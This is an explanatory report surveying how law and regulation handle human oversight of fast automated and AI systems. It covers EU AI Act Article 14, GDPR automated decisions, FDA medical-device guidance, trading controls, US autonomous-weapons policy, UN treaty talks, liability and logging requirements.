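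| US market access rule | No | Automatic blocking of orders | Controls, but no test of the algorithm | Yes |
| EU algorithmic-trading rules | No | Automatic blocking and a kill function | Yes | Yes, for five years |
| US weapons directive | No | Yes | Yes | Monitoring and data collection |
| 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

The medical and industrial guidance is advice, and the weapons directive binds only the Pentagon.

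### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
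- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Approval before each action is required only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

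Suppose a learned controller has 200 milliseconds to disconnect a failing power line. An operator can't override that action in time, but can reconnect the line a minute later or switch the controller off before a storm. On a strict reading of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, these options aren't enough, because neither lets the operator stop the disconnection as it happens. On a looser reading, an override isn't "appropriate" where it would be useless, and the designer has to rely on the other oversight measures.

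The looser reading seems to fit the text better. Article 14 allows companies to build oversight measures into the system, and the Act's preamble mentions operating constraints that the system can't override. A runtime monitor with a tested fallback action would be one example. Even on this reading, a stop button that only cut the power would often fail to meet the requirement, because stopping can be dangerous.

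No court has had to choose between these readings, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include safety components of power grids and road traffic management. It postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification, such as many medical devices.

Even then, Article 14 won't cover many of the fastest systems. The Act excludes military systems and doesn't list trading software as high-risk. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, which the EU must bring into line with the Act when it revises them. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote, so the Act wouldn't cover a conventional airbag controller or Boeing's MCAS.

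### Automated decisions about a person

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

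The right to contest an automated decision is useful when someone can undo the decision. If a bank's fraud software freezes an account at 2 a.m., the customer can ask an employee to unfreeze it in the morning. But the right to contest an insulin dose does not help a patient who is already unconscious.

The GDPR is stricter about token human approval than many rules on human oversight. According to guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision that a person reviews is still solely automated unless the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same logic, a decision that an employee has two seconds to veto would probably still count as solely automated under Article 22.

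In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

### Medical devices

The FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop devices covers equipment that measures something in a patient's body and adjusts treatment automatically, such as a machine that controls the depth of anaesthesia. The guidance applies whether engineers designed the controller by hand or trained it on data. It does not require a clinician to approve each adjustment.

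Instead, it recommends that manufacturers analyze what could go wrong with the sensor, the controller and the part that delivers treatment. They should define when the device may enter and leave automatic mode, and which fallback mode it enters after a fault. They should also test whether users understand what the device is doing and can take over. Evidence can come from patient simulations, animal studies and clinical studies, depending on the device.

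With some devices, a person who intervenes could make the outcome worse. *Artificial Intelligence* (Cobbaert, 2021), a chapter of a handbook on medical device regulation, gives the example of a machine-learning robot for eye surgery. The surgeon may know too little about the robot's state when intervening, so leaving the surgeon out of the loop may be safer. Cobbaert recommends continuous oversight and periodic reviews of results for individual patients and groups. Those reviews protect later patients, so evidence gathered before release has to justify using the robot on its first patients.

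Learned systems raise a second problem, because retraining changes the device that the regulator reviewed. US law lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. The agency's guidance for AI software, which it finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, divides the plan into three parts:

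1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with criteria it must meet.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

For example, a pump manufacturer could get permission to retrain its glucose forecast on data from a new sensor, provided the new version predicts low glucose at least as well as the old one. If an update failed that test, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. Extending the pump to small children would normally need a new application because it changes the intended use.

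Such a plan is only as reliable as its tests, and the risk of passing a harmful update grows as more are tested. If a test wrongly passes one harmful update in 20, and developers test ten harmful updates over several years, there is a 40% chance that at least one reaches patients.

### Trading

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers that send orders to US exchanges or give customers access to them. The broker must have controls that block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, are obviously wrong in price or size, or look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must manage these controls itself and can't leave them to the customer whose orders they restrict. It must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

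The rule applies equally to orders from a person, a fixed program or a learned model. It does not require the broker to test the algorithm's strategy, and it does not mention kill switches, although exchanges offer them.

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, requires them to test and monitor their trading algorithms, and a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6 sets out the details. Automatic controls must check each order's price, value and volume before it goes out, and limit the number of messages the firm sends. Firms must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. When a firm first uses an algorithm, it has to limit the number of products, orders, positions and markets involved.

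One of the automatic controls involves a person. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. The employee doesn't have to react quickly, because trading has already stopped.

The kill function is much slower than the checks before each order. RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds of a problem. At the rate of Knight Capital's faulty router, about 7,400 trades would go through in that time. Cancelling outstanding orders also does not reverse completed trades. The checks before each order therefore provide most of the protection in the first seconds, and the kill function limits what happens after that.

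### The US standard for autonomous weapons

The DoD directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Commanders can therefore exercise their judgment when they choose the weapon, the place and the time.

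In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is accurate only if the loop includes the earlier decision to activate the weapon.

The directive exempts systems that defend against time-critical or saturation attacks only from the senior officials' review. They must still meet the standard of human judgment and go through testing and legal review. They must also be "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a gun engages a new target every four seconds and its operator needs ten seconds to recognize a mistake, it will have engaged three targets by then. Whether the supervision is adequate depends on how much damage those three engagements could do, and the directive doesn't specify how much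 is unacceptable.

Another exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. It isn't limited to time-critical attacks, so such a weapon could be exempt from the senior review even if there were time to consult someone. The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber operations.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress added a provision on notification of these waivers to the defense act for 2026, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's last revision of the directive, in January 2023, clarified the process without adding major limits on developing autonomous weapons.

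### Changes to US weapons policy in 2026

On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the directive to be updated within 90 days, by September 3, and reviewed every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle until then. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to use it to tighten the definitions. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether a new version has replaced it.

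The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Corrective action could include fixing the software after a wrongful attack, so this is a weaker requirement than being able to stop the attack.

The Pentagon is also speeding up some approvals. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28 covers counter-drone weapons and sensors, many of which have to act within seconds. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days. Military services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials will issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Under the memo, commanders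 are to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of use. Considering both is reasonable when drones are attacking a base, but the shorter process leaves reviewers less time to find faults that no operator could correct later. The memo does not change the rules on using these weapons.

Monitoring after deployment is another weak point. The directive requires weapons that go through senior review to have a monitoring regime before they are fielded. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered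 only ten of more than 300. But the office that handles training on the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized positions.

Congress may add a stricter rule. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the 2027 defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Negotiators were still working on the final bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. By contrast, the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

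### The UN weapons talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026, the convention's review conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years on the subject.

The conference gave a group of government experts a mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The group now has to produce a text rather than only hold more discussions. But the UN secretary-general had wanted states to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

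About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, but a treaty negotiated there might not include the countries that make the most advanced weapons.

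The Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty would probably still allow a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, within limits on its use.

The laws of war already apply to all autonomous weapons. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. But the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, so they have to judge in advance whether every attack it might carry out would meet these requirements.

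### Power plants and factories

In December 2025, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, with partners in several other countries, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as power generation and water treatment. The guidance advises operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where the benefits justify those risks, assign clear responsibility, keep humans involved, and have fallbacks available.

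The agencies distinguish between types of AI and advise that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these settings. They also warn that operators may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

A person can stay involved when AI recommends a maintenance date or a more efficient pump setting, but not when a turbine has to shut down within milliseconds. For such fast decisions, the advice favours keeping rule-based protection separate from the AI, so that an error in the AI cannot disable it. Rule-based protection can still cause problems, as the relays in the Iberian blackout did, but engineers can test its settings against a written specification.

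### Who is liable

If no operator could have prevented the harm, blaming the operator would usually create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Courts and regulators can instead consider whether responsibility lies with the manufacturer, or with the organization that chose the system, configured it and decided where to use it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a company doesn't obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely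 if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce.

Harm alone doesn't prove a defect, because a defibrillator that gives one patient an unnecessary shock may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect. The injured person also has to show what would have happened without the defect. Suppose a defect delays a car's automatic brakes by half a second and the car hits a pedestrian at 13 m/s. The defect caused the injury if the car would have stopped in time without the delay, but it caused very little of the injury if the car would still have hit the pedestrian at 12 m/s.

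The EU had also planned a directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs these claims. For instance, a hospital could be negligent if it used a dosing system on patients outside the system's operating envelope.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how an authorized car drives itself. A company has to take responsibility for the car's behaviour instead. The person can still be at fault for ignoring a valid request to take over, so who is responsible may depend on how much warning they get. The government planned to bring the full scheme into effect in 2027.

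In the United States, people can sue manufacturers under state law, but in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court barred most of these claims over the design of medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, including implanted defibrillators. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer departed from what the FDA approved. For these devices, the evidence gathered before release therefore affects both safety and the patient's chance of compensation.

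Victims of military systems have even fewer options. In 1988, a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship had Aegis, a largely rule-based air defence system, but the crew decided to fire after mistaking the airliner for a fighter. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed claims against the government and the companies that built the system. The United States later paid the victims' families under a settlement with Iran, without admitting liability.

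### What the logs have to show

Suppose someone's glucose falls dangerously low overnight while an automatic pump is running. The sensor may have read too high, the software may have miscalculated, or the user may have entered a meal and then not eaten it. A log of insulin doses alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Investigators need:

- the sensor readings the system received, with their times
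- the software version and settings in use
- the action the system proposed, and any change the runtime monitor made
- the command sent and the action the equipment carried out
- alarms, requests for help, and what people did in response
- lost connections and other faults
- what happened afterwards

Log entries on human decisions matter as much as those on the machine's. If the Waymo car in Austin had recorded only its own decisions, investigators might have missed the remote worker's wrong answer and blamed the car's software for passing the school bus.

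Engineers who have the inputs and the exact software version can also replay the event and test whether a different setting or an earlier alarm would have changed the system's action. The replay can't show what the patient's body or the other car would have done next, so investigators need a model to estimate that. If a learned system chooses between actions at random, its log should include the probability of each choice, because off-policy evaluation needs those probabilities.

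Existing record-keeping rules vary by industry. US regulations for insulin pumps that take commands from separate software require a record of doses, commands and confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and connection failures. UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to record when they were active, when they signalled the driver to take over and when they began an emergency manoeuvre. These records help establish whether the person or the system was driving, but not why the system failed to detect an obstacle. In EU markets, high-frequency traders must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time, because investigators can't tell which program acted first if the clocks disagree by more than the time between trades.

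The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but for most systems it doesn't list which events to log. It requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other laws require longer. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A company that deletes its logs after six months could therefore comply with the AI Act and still have no record of the system's decision by the time someone sues.
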